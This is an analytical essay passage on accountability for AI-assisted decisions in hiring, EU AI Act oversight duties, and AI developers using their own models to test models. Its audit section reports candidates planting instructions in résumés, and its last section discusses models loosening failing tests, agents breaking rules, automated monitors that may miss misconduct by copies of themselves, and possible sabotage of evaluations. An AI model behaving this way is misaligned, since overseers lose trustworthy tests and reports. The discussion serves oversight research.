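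Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weak evidence about bias. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so rejections will dominate both groups. It would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded at each group of employers. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and Workday says the data the parties exchanged contain no ages.

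### Whether the vendor should answer

The case for vendor liability is strongest when only the vendor can detect the problem. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants under forty and 100 over forty, all equally qualified, and its software advances 20 of the younger applicants and 15 of the older ones. The gap is five percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.4 points, so it could easily be chance. If 500 employers had the same results and the vendor combined the comparisons made within each employer, the standard error would fall to about 0.24 points. The gap would then be about twenty times its standard error, which chance could not plausibly explain.

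The vendor can run this test only if it has information about age. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. That claim is compatible with the missing ages, because Workday could test with data that the parties did not exchange. If a court held vendors responsible for disparate impact, they would have a strong reason to collect age data or to run tests that do not need it.

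Workday can argue that vendors shouldn't be liable because employers set many of the criteria. An employer might demand a recent degree, which would disadvantage older applicants even if the software applied the rule perfectly. It would be unfair to hold the vendor liable for that. The agent theory allows for this objection in principle, since liability depends on what the employer has delegated, but separating the employer's rule from the vendor's model could take years of litigation. Vendors might also respond by making a recruiter click to confirm each rejection, which would help them argue that they had decided nothing but barely change the outcomes for applicants.

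A vendor's liability as an agent adds to the employer's liability. Lin quoted the Supreme Court's warning that employers cannot avoid their responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programmes. Connecticut has gone further, and since 1 October 2026 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Employers could still become less careful if they believed that someone else would pay. Mobley sued only Workday, and by the 2024 ruling he had not accused any particular employer of discriminating against him. If other applicants do the same, employers may reasonably conclude that the vendor is more likely to be sued.

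Holding both the vendor and the employer liable seems the better rule when the vendor's model affects the choice and the employer acts on its output. The argument for holding only employers liable is that employers who have to pay for discrimination will demand better software. An appeals court had used similar reasoning to protect individual supervisors, whom an employer can discipline. Lin thought it did not carry over to Workday, since nobody had alleged that customers tightly controlled its algorithms. Customers can switch a feature off, but they first need a reason to suspect that it discriminates.

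### What contracts assign

A vendor can also use its contracts to make customers responsible for checking its product. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied such terms for coding agents, AI systems that write software and submit changes for approval. They compared eighteen policy documents from seven providers with the documentation for four tools and for the platforms where the tools' changes are approved.

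The terms of one tool, Cursor, make the user responsible for evaluating whether to use any suggestion. Yet its documentation describes a product that can evaluate a change itself and record an approval if the risk falls below a threshold a person set earlier. If the change later caused a failure, an investigator would find the approval, but nothing in the documentation that Farrag and Saber collected would show that the user had done the checking the terms require. Two other tools instead require a person to act before a change joins the main code.

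The study covers what vendors publish, not what programmers do, and it has not been peer reviewed. Independent readers refuted five of its eight claims that something was absent from the documentation, so its claims about missing records need some caution. A human name in the log would not settle the matter either, because, as Farrag and Saber point out, an approval never recorded what the reviewer understood, even before AI wrote any of the code.

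The same arrangement in hiring would be convenient for a vendor. Its contract could require the employer to review every recommendation while its software closed applications overnight, and the log would list the rejections without showing who made them. Such a term might settle which company pays, but it should not defeat an applicant's claim, because the applicant did not agree to it and, under Lin's test, the court asks what work the employer handed over.

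### What an employer can test

An employer can find some faults without thousands of real applicants by sending the system invented résumés that differ in one respect and comparing the results. Roy and colleagues tested four language models this way in a November 2026 audit, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They asked for judgements in six ways, including pass or fail, a score and a ranking, and then tested who could alter the result.

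| What the employer wants to know | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system notice better qualifications? | Change the qualifications on a résumé | Scores generally distinguished candidates better than pass or fail |
| Does the order of candidates matter? | Swap two résumés that the model compares | The order significantly changed which one it chose |
| Does the name matter? | Change only the name | Little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste |
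| Can staff without permission change a decision? | Request an exception as an ordinary user | Success fell from about 65% to as little as 1% with controls |
| Can a candidate change it? | Put an instruction to the AI in the résumé | Success fell from about 96% to below 6% with controls |

The controls gave the model each requester's identity and permissions, and marked the résumé as evidence instead of instructions. They preserve an important part of decision authority, because a recruiter may ask for an assessment but only an administrator can waive a job requirement. They worked better for some models and uses than for others, so an employer would have to test its own configuration, and test it again after the vendor changed the model.

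The result on names is encouraging, although Roy and colleagues cite other audits that did find racial and gender disparities. The test is also narrower than Mobley's claim. Changing only the name can show whether a model treats two otherwise identical people differently. A model could pass that test and still have a disparate impact if it gives lower scores for employment gaps or old graduation dates that are more common in one group. An employer could also vary those details and compare outcomes across groups of its real applicants.

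An employer should be wary of the model's explanations. Roy and colleagues found that the models' decisions often diverged from the reasons they gave. Some successful attempts to manipulate a model left its decision inconsistent with its own assessment of the candidate's qualifications. An employer that files the explanation as its reason for rejecting someone may be unable to defend that reason in court.

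## The EU AI Act's division of duties between provider, deployer and overseer

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns duties before anyone applies for a job, whereas the court in the Workday case has to decide after the rejections how much of the hiring a software company took over. The Act divides these duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer, and it describes what the person overseeing the system must be able to do. The heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The rules for those uses do not apply until December 2027.

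*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes a municipality that began preparing early for the Act. The municipality was considering an AI recruitment tool, and an independent auditor assessed both the tool and the municipality's own hiring process against the Act. The tool's chatbot asks applicants questions and records their answers. A separate scoring module translates each answer, scores it without using the others, and adds up the weighted scores. Recruiters then see a ranked list. The developer classified the tool as high-risk but stressed that it only supports recruiters, who make the decisions.

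Brännström co-owns the auditing firm, so some caution is warranted about the paper's praise for the method, but less about its account of how the tool works.

### What the developer has to build

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically, so that people can later trace what went wrong. Under Article 13, the developer must supply instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act, lists what the developer must enable an overseer to do:

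- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- stop the system safely

The recruitment tool let a recruiter open any applicant's file and see each question, answer and score, but she could not edit a score to correct the ranking. If she disagreed with the ranking, she had to keep her own record of what the order should have been, whereas accepting it took no effort. The tool probably still satisfies the wording of Article 14, because she could disregard the ranking.

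A ranked list also makes some errors harder to notice than others. If 200 people apply and a recruiter opens only the top 20 files, she may notice a score that is too high but not one that is too low, because that applicant is among the 180 whose files she never opened.

The assessment also found that outsourced human assessors, not the AI, scored some questions, and that the recruiter's screen did not show which scores were theirs. A recruiter can hardly interpret a score correctly without knowing whether a person or a model produced it. The assessors saw the whole interview rather than one translated answer at a time, which gave them more clues to an applicant's background. The developer's tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most used scoring models, but its tests and risk management did not fully cover the human scoring.

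### What the deployer has to arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The municipality would have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It would have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system appeared to pose a serious risk, the municipality would have to suspend it and report the risk. It would also have to tell applicants that it was using the system on them.

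Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and work. The municipality considered three ways of using the tool for jobs that attract many applicants.

| Arrangement | What recruiters would have to go on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tool filters applicants first, and the municipality then discards its scores | Their own assessment of a video interview | A recruiter may never see someone the filter wrongly excluded |
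| Recruiters see the tool's score beside their own assessment | Both | No rule explains how to reconcile the two |
| The tool replaces the video interview and produces the shortlist | The tool's scores and the written answers | Recruiters have little independent basis for disagreeing |

All three arrangements use the same software and could use the same recruiters. Even a well-trained recruiter with full authority to reject the ranking would be in a much weaker position under the third arrangement than under the first. A regulator could read "necessary support" to include enough time and information to form an independent view. But the Act sets no minimum for either, so a deployer could reasonably claim to comply with any of the three.

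Three months after the assessment, the municipality had introduced new checkpoints and documentation routines in its hiring process. Brännström and colleagues did not test whether recruiters would catch wrong scores, because the assessment took place before the municipality deployed the tool.

### Who can be fined

Regulators will be able to fine a developer that sells a system people cannot properly oversee, and a deployer that appoints overseers without the necessary training or authority. *Human Oversight*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 14 at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. Under Article 99, the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower for small ones. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies, so the municipality might face no fine.

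The recruiter who oversees the tool has no duties of her own under the Act. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". An employee uses the tool under her employer's authority, so the employer is the deployer. A self-employed recruiter who bought the tool for her own business would be a deployer.

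Article 14 requires the developer to make it possible for the recruiter to reject a score, but it does not oblige her to reject a bad one, so a regulator cannot fine her for approving what the system recommended. This gives her some protection against becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system she had little control over. Her employer can still discipline her for the approval, and the Act does not prevent a municipality from blaming a recruiter for errors she had no time to find.

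### Whether it pays to call a system evidence

A developer can avoid most of these duties if its system qualifies for an exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption is for systems that have a listed high-risk use but pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It covers four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
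- detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a preparatory task for an assessment

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use "preparatory" much more narrowly than ordinary language does. In the ordinary sense, every score, match and summary is preparatory if a person decides afterwards, so a developer could escape the rules by leaving final approval to a recruiter. Under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a system exempt. A system that gives the reviewer general information may be doing preparatory work, but one that produces a "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" plays a decisive role.

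| What the system does | Position in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Sorts visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Can be exempt |
| Refers a benefits official to the relevant law and internal guidance | Can be exempt |
| Marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the official | Not a narrow procedural task |
| Writes a job description from skills that a recruiter has listed | Exempt |
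| Decides for itself which skills the job requires | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter who can override the ranking | High-risk |

The exemption also does not cover any system that profiles people, as SCHUFA's scoring does. A tool that scores job applicants profiles them almost by definition. A developer cannot avoid the rule by splitting its product into small modules, because the European Commission would assess the modules together if their combined output materially influenced a decision.

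Under this reading, a developer gains very little by calling a score mere evidence. The developer of the recruitment tool, for example, described it as support and still classified it as high-risk.

The label is more useful in less obvious cases. In the invented benefits office, the finding about the March wages is a specific evaluation of the man's case, and probably profiling too. If the developer removed the finding and sold only a "neutral" summary that still put the bank deposit first, the caseworker might reach the same wrong conclusion. A regulator could argue that choosing what to put first is a value judgement, which the draft guidelines do not accept as a narrow procedural task. But the developer itself makes the initial assessment, and the guidelines do not discuss this kind of summary.

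Exempt systems must still be registered in an EU database, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes, so regulators can find them. Regulators can fine a developer if they decide it misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The guidelines are not binding, even in their final form, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act classifies a system by the purpose its developer gives it, including in advertising, whereas the SCHUFA ruling made a credit score's legal status depend on how heavily banks relied on it. A developer can therefore know its duties before it sells the system. The European Commission adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the marketing promotes those uses.

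Clearly excluding high-risk uses can still benefit the developer of a general-purpose system. If an employer turns a chatbot that was not sold for hiring into a tool for ranking applicants, the employer can take on the provider's duties. The original developer normally has to help by supplying documentation and technical access. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to document a model it did not build, with no right to the developer's help.

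### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from a camera. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate, although mistakes by these authorities can lead to detention.

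Even where it applies, the two-person check is weaker than it sounds. The word "separately" should stop the second examiner from simply endorsing the first one's choice, but both would still be comparing the same two faces. Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested in Detroit despite two approvals.

Article 26 also generally requires police who search recorded footage to get approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime, and the search that produced Williams's name would seem to fall within that exception. Police also may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone "based solely" on the search result. A detective who added a line-up, as in Detroit, could say he had not relied solely on the match.

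The recording duties may prove more useful. Police must document each use in the case file and send annual reports to regulators, so a European regulator may be able to count searches that no one has counted nationally in the United States.

### What a rejected applicant can find out

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers most of the listed high-risk systems and applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

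This right covers some people whom Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because it applies even if a human genuinely made the decision. An applicant could ask what part the ranking played without first proving that the recruiter merely followed it. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it does not cover systems exempt under Article 6(3).

The municipality might struggle to give an accurate answer. Its recruiters could see every score, but not whether a model or an outsourced assessor had produced it. If an assessor had scored the interview, a recruiter could mistakenly but honestly tell the applicant that AI had evaluated her. The municipality could avoid this with a purchase contract that requires the developer to identify the source of each score.

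Article 86 also does not require anyone to reconsider the application. If the explanation reveals a mistake, the applicant has to use another law to get it corrected.

### Whether each party can answer for its part

The Act sensibly divides duties according to what each party controls. The developer decides whether recruiters can edit scores, and it can fix a fault for all its customers at once. The municipality decides how many applications each recruiter handles and what other information she receives. Neither should be able to pass its duties to the other or to the recruiter. The Act also requires developers to explain the system's limits to deployers, and deployers to report serious incidents to developers. This arrangement is much better than a contract that makes the user responsible for checking everything.

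Effective oversight depends on how the provider's measures fit with the deployer's arrangements. Under Article 14, the provider must build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both, before putting the system on the market. It may not know then whether a customer will use the tool as a filter, as a second opinion or as a replacement for interviews. Critics can fairly say that the Act makes providers responsible for solving an organisational problem in workplaces they have never seen. A provider could describe suitable arrangements for each use, but the deployer would still decide how many people to employ.

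Brännström and colleagues found that the developer's statement of intended use both promoted human oversight and deferred responsibility. The developer could say that recruiters made the decisions, even though recruiters received a ranking they could not change. Deployers can shift responsibility too. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the Act reports, from experience rather than a survey, that many treat their obligations as "the vendor's job". Together, these two attitudes would leave nobody responsible for oversight.

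Brännström and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead accept responsibility for specific parts of the decision. The recruitment tool's developer might guarantee that each answer's score met a stated standard of accuracy, while the municipality would remain responsible for choosing which questions mattered and whom to hire. This seems more useful than a general statement that a human decides, because an auditor could check whether the developer had met that guarantee.

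The provision on automation bias says overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. The more basic problem is that people can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. Training did not protect the physicians in Qazi's trial from wrong advice. A recruiter could likewise pass a course on automation bias and still accept every wrong score.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise automation bias. Without such standards, a regulator can inspect training certificates and job descriptions but will struggle to tell whether the oversight works. The Act does not require a deployer to measure what share of the system's errors its overseers catch.

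There is an argument for leaving this open, because an acceptable rate for missed tumours would make little sense for job applications, and legislators are poorly placed to choose either figure. Technical standards under the Act were supposed to supply the detail, but they are late.

### The new timetable

The delay in preparing standards was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that took effect on 27 July, also cites slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

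The Omnibus barely changed the substance of the oversight rules. It did not amend Articles 12 to 14 or Article 26, though it weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Employers must now take measures to support "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They will still have to assign oversight of a high-risk system to someone competent.

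Systems already in use before the new dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private employer that bought the recruitment tool in November 2027 might therefore never have to make it comply if its design stayed much the same. This gives some employers a reason to buy early and developers a reason to avoid major improvements. For systems intended for public authorities, the European Commission gives a deadline of 2 August 2030. Mayer Brown considers it unclear whether the Omnibus changes the dates for authorities.

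There is still little official advice on how to oversee a system. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain only which systems are high-risk. The Commission has promised further guidelines on the requirements for those systems and on the duties of developers and deployers. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from a privacy think tank, listed guidelines on the general requirements, risk management and quality management as still to come in July. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, but authorities in other countries do not have to follow it.

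### Who pays after harm

A fine under the AI Act goes to the state, not to the person the system harmed. That person may be able to claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of harm that a defective product causes, even if it was not negligent.

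The directive includes rules that help claimants when one party produces the evidence and another makes the decision. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective if the product failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, so a breach of the AI Act might help a claimant. The manufacturer's liability does not shrink because someone else also contributed to the harm. If a doctor carelessly followed defective diagnostic software, the software company could not use the doctor's mistake to avoid paying the injured patient.

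But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Neither discrimination nor a purely economic loss, such as a lost job or benefit, is enough for a claim by itself. The warehouse worker could not use the directive to recover his disability allowance. If losing his flat caused diagnosed depression, he could try to claim for that, but he would have to connect the illness to a defect in the software.

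The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims under national law easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a developer or deployer had been at fault, and met certain other conditions, a court could have presumed that the fault had led to the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

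The withdrawn directive would have done little for most people whose cases a human decides. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a person's own assessment and action where the AI system "only provided information or advice". The Commission reasoned that a court could trace such harm to a person as easily as if there had been no AI. This reasoning is doubtful when a caseworker has four minutes to check a finding she did not produce.

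| Harm | Revised Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor follows defective software and injures a patient | Covers the injury | Would not have helped, because the software only advised |
| A bank's software refuses a loan automatically | Does not cover the lost loan | Could have made fault easier to connect to the refusal |
| A recruiter rejects someone because of a wrong ranking | Does not cover the lost job | Would not have helped, because the recruiter decided |
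| Police arrest someone after a false face match | Does not cover the loss of liberty by itself | Would not have helped, because an officer decided |

People in the last three rows may have other remedies. An applicant can sue an employer for discrimination, and once she has shown facts that suggest it, EU equality law requires the employer to disprove it. Under the GDPR, people can seek compensation from an organisation that handled their data unlawfully. National law may provide damages for a wrongful arrest.

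An ordinary mistake in handling a job application is harder to remedy. Suppose the recruitment tool mistranslates an applicant's answer, gives it a low score and ranks her 140th, and no recruiter opens her file. The error has nothing to do with her sex, age or ethnicity, and it has not made her ill. From December 2027 she may be able to ask for an explanation, and a regulator may be able to fine the developer. Neither directive would have compensated her for missing out on the job, and many national courts are reluctant to award damages for purely economic loss caused by carelessness.

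## AI developers that use their own models to judge their models

When a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI considers releasing a new AI model, it produces most of the evidence about the model's dangers, judges that evidence, and earns money if the release goes ahead. Its own AI models also do a growing share of the testing. By contrast, the recruitment tool's developer and the municipality were separate organisations, and an outside auditor examined both.

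### How a developer decides

Before releasing a model, a developer tests its capabilities and behaviour, and staff write up the results in a long public report called a *system card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, describes how the company divides this work. Specialist teams, including ones for biological and cyber risks, test the model and summarise their findings. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, writes a critique of the summary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive both documents and decide which level of safeguards the model needs.

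Anthropic has a producer, a verifier and a decision-maker, and it is clear who is formally responsible. This resembles the separation that the benefits office had before it closed its records unit, but all three work for the company that wants to sell the model. Anthropic also ran every test in the card except those it attributes to outside testers.

Other developers have similar arrangements. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

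For Opus 4.6, one of the hardest questions was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. A yes would have triggered stricter requirements. Low benchmark scores would have made it easy to answer no, but the model had roughly reached the cutoff, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with the tools then available or expected soon, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

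That is thin evidence for an important decision. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff, a unanimous no would be compatible with about 17% of all staff thinking yes. They also worked for the company whose product they were assessing, and replacing an AI evaluator with a person does not remove a conflict of interest if the person works for the developer.

Some developers also write a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. Anthropic's policy requires a similar "affirmative case" for models that cross the research threshold. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it could not confidently rule out that the model was close to the threshold.

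Unlike a list of test results, a safety case requires the developer to explain why its evidence justifies going ahead, but it cannot be more reliable than the results it uses.

### Where Claude already does the testing

Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It warned that a model with harmful aims could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

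Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it considered such aims unlikely in models trained by its current methods and had found no evidence of them in this one. The second reason is partly circular, since a fault in the testing software could have hidden the evidence. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about the model's system card, similarly criticizes Anthropic for acknowledging the circularity without resolving it.

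A more ordinary failure seems more likely to me than deliberate sabotage, so readers don't have to believe that models are hostile to be worried.

An engineer short of time asks the model why a test keeps failing. The model misreads the problem and loosens the test, and the engineer accepts the change because the error message is gone. The caseworker with four minutes per file is in much the same position. By June 2026, human code review had become the bottleneck for work inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

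Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to help grade mathematical proofs and review transcripts when it assessed that model's more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online summary *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic later judged the risk from another model, Opus 4.8, to be low, and noted that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview. A mistake in assessing one model could therefore carry over into judgements about others.

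In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages and used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

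The raters put less than 1% of the work in the "leads" category in February and 26% in August. A constant tendency to give Claude too much credit could not explain this rise. At most 1% of the work can have been wrongly rated "leads" in February, so at the same error rate, at least 25 of August's 26 percentage points would be correct. But the error rate may have changed, for instance if Claude now writes more of the records that the raters read. People could test this by rating a random sample of the same tasks. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index with outside validation.

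Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Like a low override rate, this could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block.

Another system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, after which about 50 reach a person. The system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so it must examine between 50 and 100 million a week. People therefore see roughly one in every 1 to 2 million by this route. That may be the only affordable way to monitor so many agents. But AI chooses the cases that people see, and the published figures do not include how many serious cases it misses.

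### When the same model proposes and approves

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how a research team can limit the dangers of this arrangement. The researchers asked agents built on Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Two of the three list Anthropic as an affiliation.

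An agent would read earlier research, choose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, read the code and approved it only if it followed the rules on what data the agent could use. Another monitor compared the code with the paper. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours.

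If Opus 4.8 tended to overlook some flaw in a method, both the agent and the monitor might miss it. The researchers therefore added safeguards that did not depend on the monitor's judgement. For each problem, they withheld one benchmark from the agents, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten problems.

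The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. It took them 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour for each agent, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as directly comparable, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how well they did.

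The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8 itself. After 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This result is weaker evidence because Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

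After the main runs, the researchers used AI to look for rule-breaking by the agents, and Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from those 39 cases. The count depends on Opus 4.8 recognising misconduct by other copies of itself, so it may be too low. The study's approach also requires a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may not extend to research whose success is hard to measure.

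Anthropic calls the same study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on its blog. That title adds "reliably" and drops "well-characterized", the word that limits the claim.

### Research without a fixed target

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on harder, open-ended work. They gave agents built on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one agent assigned to each paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

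The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as real findings. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unused. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems when the researchers gave it one of the questions.

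The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mainly added caveats and continued with the same unpromising approach. The AI reviewers had produced useful evidence, but the agents made poor decisions with it. A person with the authority to stop the project could have done so after a few of those reviews.

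Two papers are a small sample. The authors knew an AI had written them and may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

### Two problems that need different remedies

*Correlated error*, which Ghanem analysed in AI models that write and test code, occurs when the producer of evidence and its checker share faults. If an AI reviewer misses 10% of the flaws in a set of tests and a copy of it misses 80% of those, the developer has doubled the amount of checking but only reduced the missed flaws from 10% to 8%. They would fall to 1% if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated.

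A *conflict of interest* exists when one company produces the evidence and gains from the decision. It can distort the evidence even when the checkers are independent and competent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If a poor paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 40 gets in is

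1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The reviewers might have no stake in the result, but the public would still get a misleading impression.

| Remedy | Effect on correlated error | Effect on conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a second copy of the same model | Small | None |
| The developer adds another company's model | Helps if the two models make different mistakes | None |
| The developer's staff recheck a random sample by hand | Helps if they do not see the AI's verdict first | Small |
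| An outsider sees every result but relies on the developer's AI to summarise them | Small | Helps |
| An outsider runs its own tests and can publish the results | Helps | Helps if the outsider does not depend on the developer for money or access |

In response to the Opus 4.6 card, Peter Wildeford called for "independent third-party evaluators with real authority", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The same commentary objects that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude, and that outside testers had only days to do their work.

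### What outside evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. This should help limit selective disclosure, because the evaluators could see results the company would rather not publish. The plan does not list stopping a release among their tasks.

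A separate project by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, gives some idea of how such access might work. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

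Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say whether those conclusions depended on the removed material, so readers know roughly how much they cannot check.

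Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other companies, which would make the risks worse. This concern is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic. Anthropic could reconcile the two interests by showing the redacted evidence in confidence to a regulator or a second evaluator. European credit agencies already have to do something similar when they claim that part of a score is a trade secret.

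In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful, and the public would probably not have learned of it from an internal review. But METR could only publish its view, and Anthropic still decides what the threshold means and what to do about it. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

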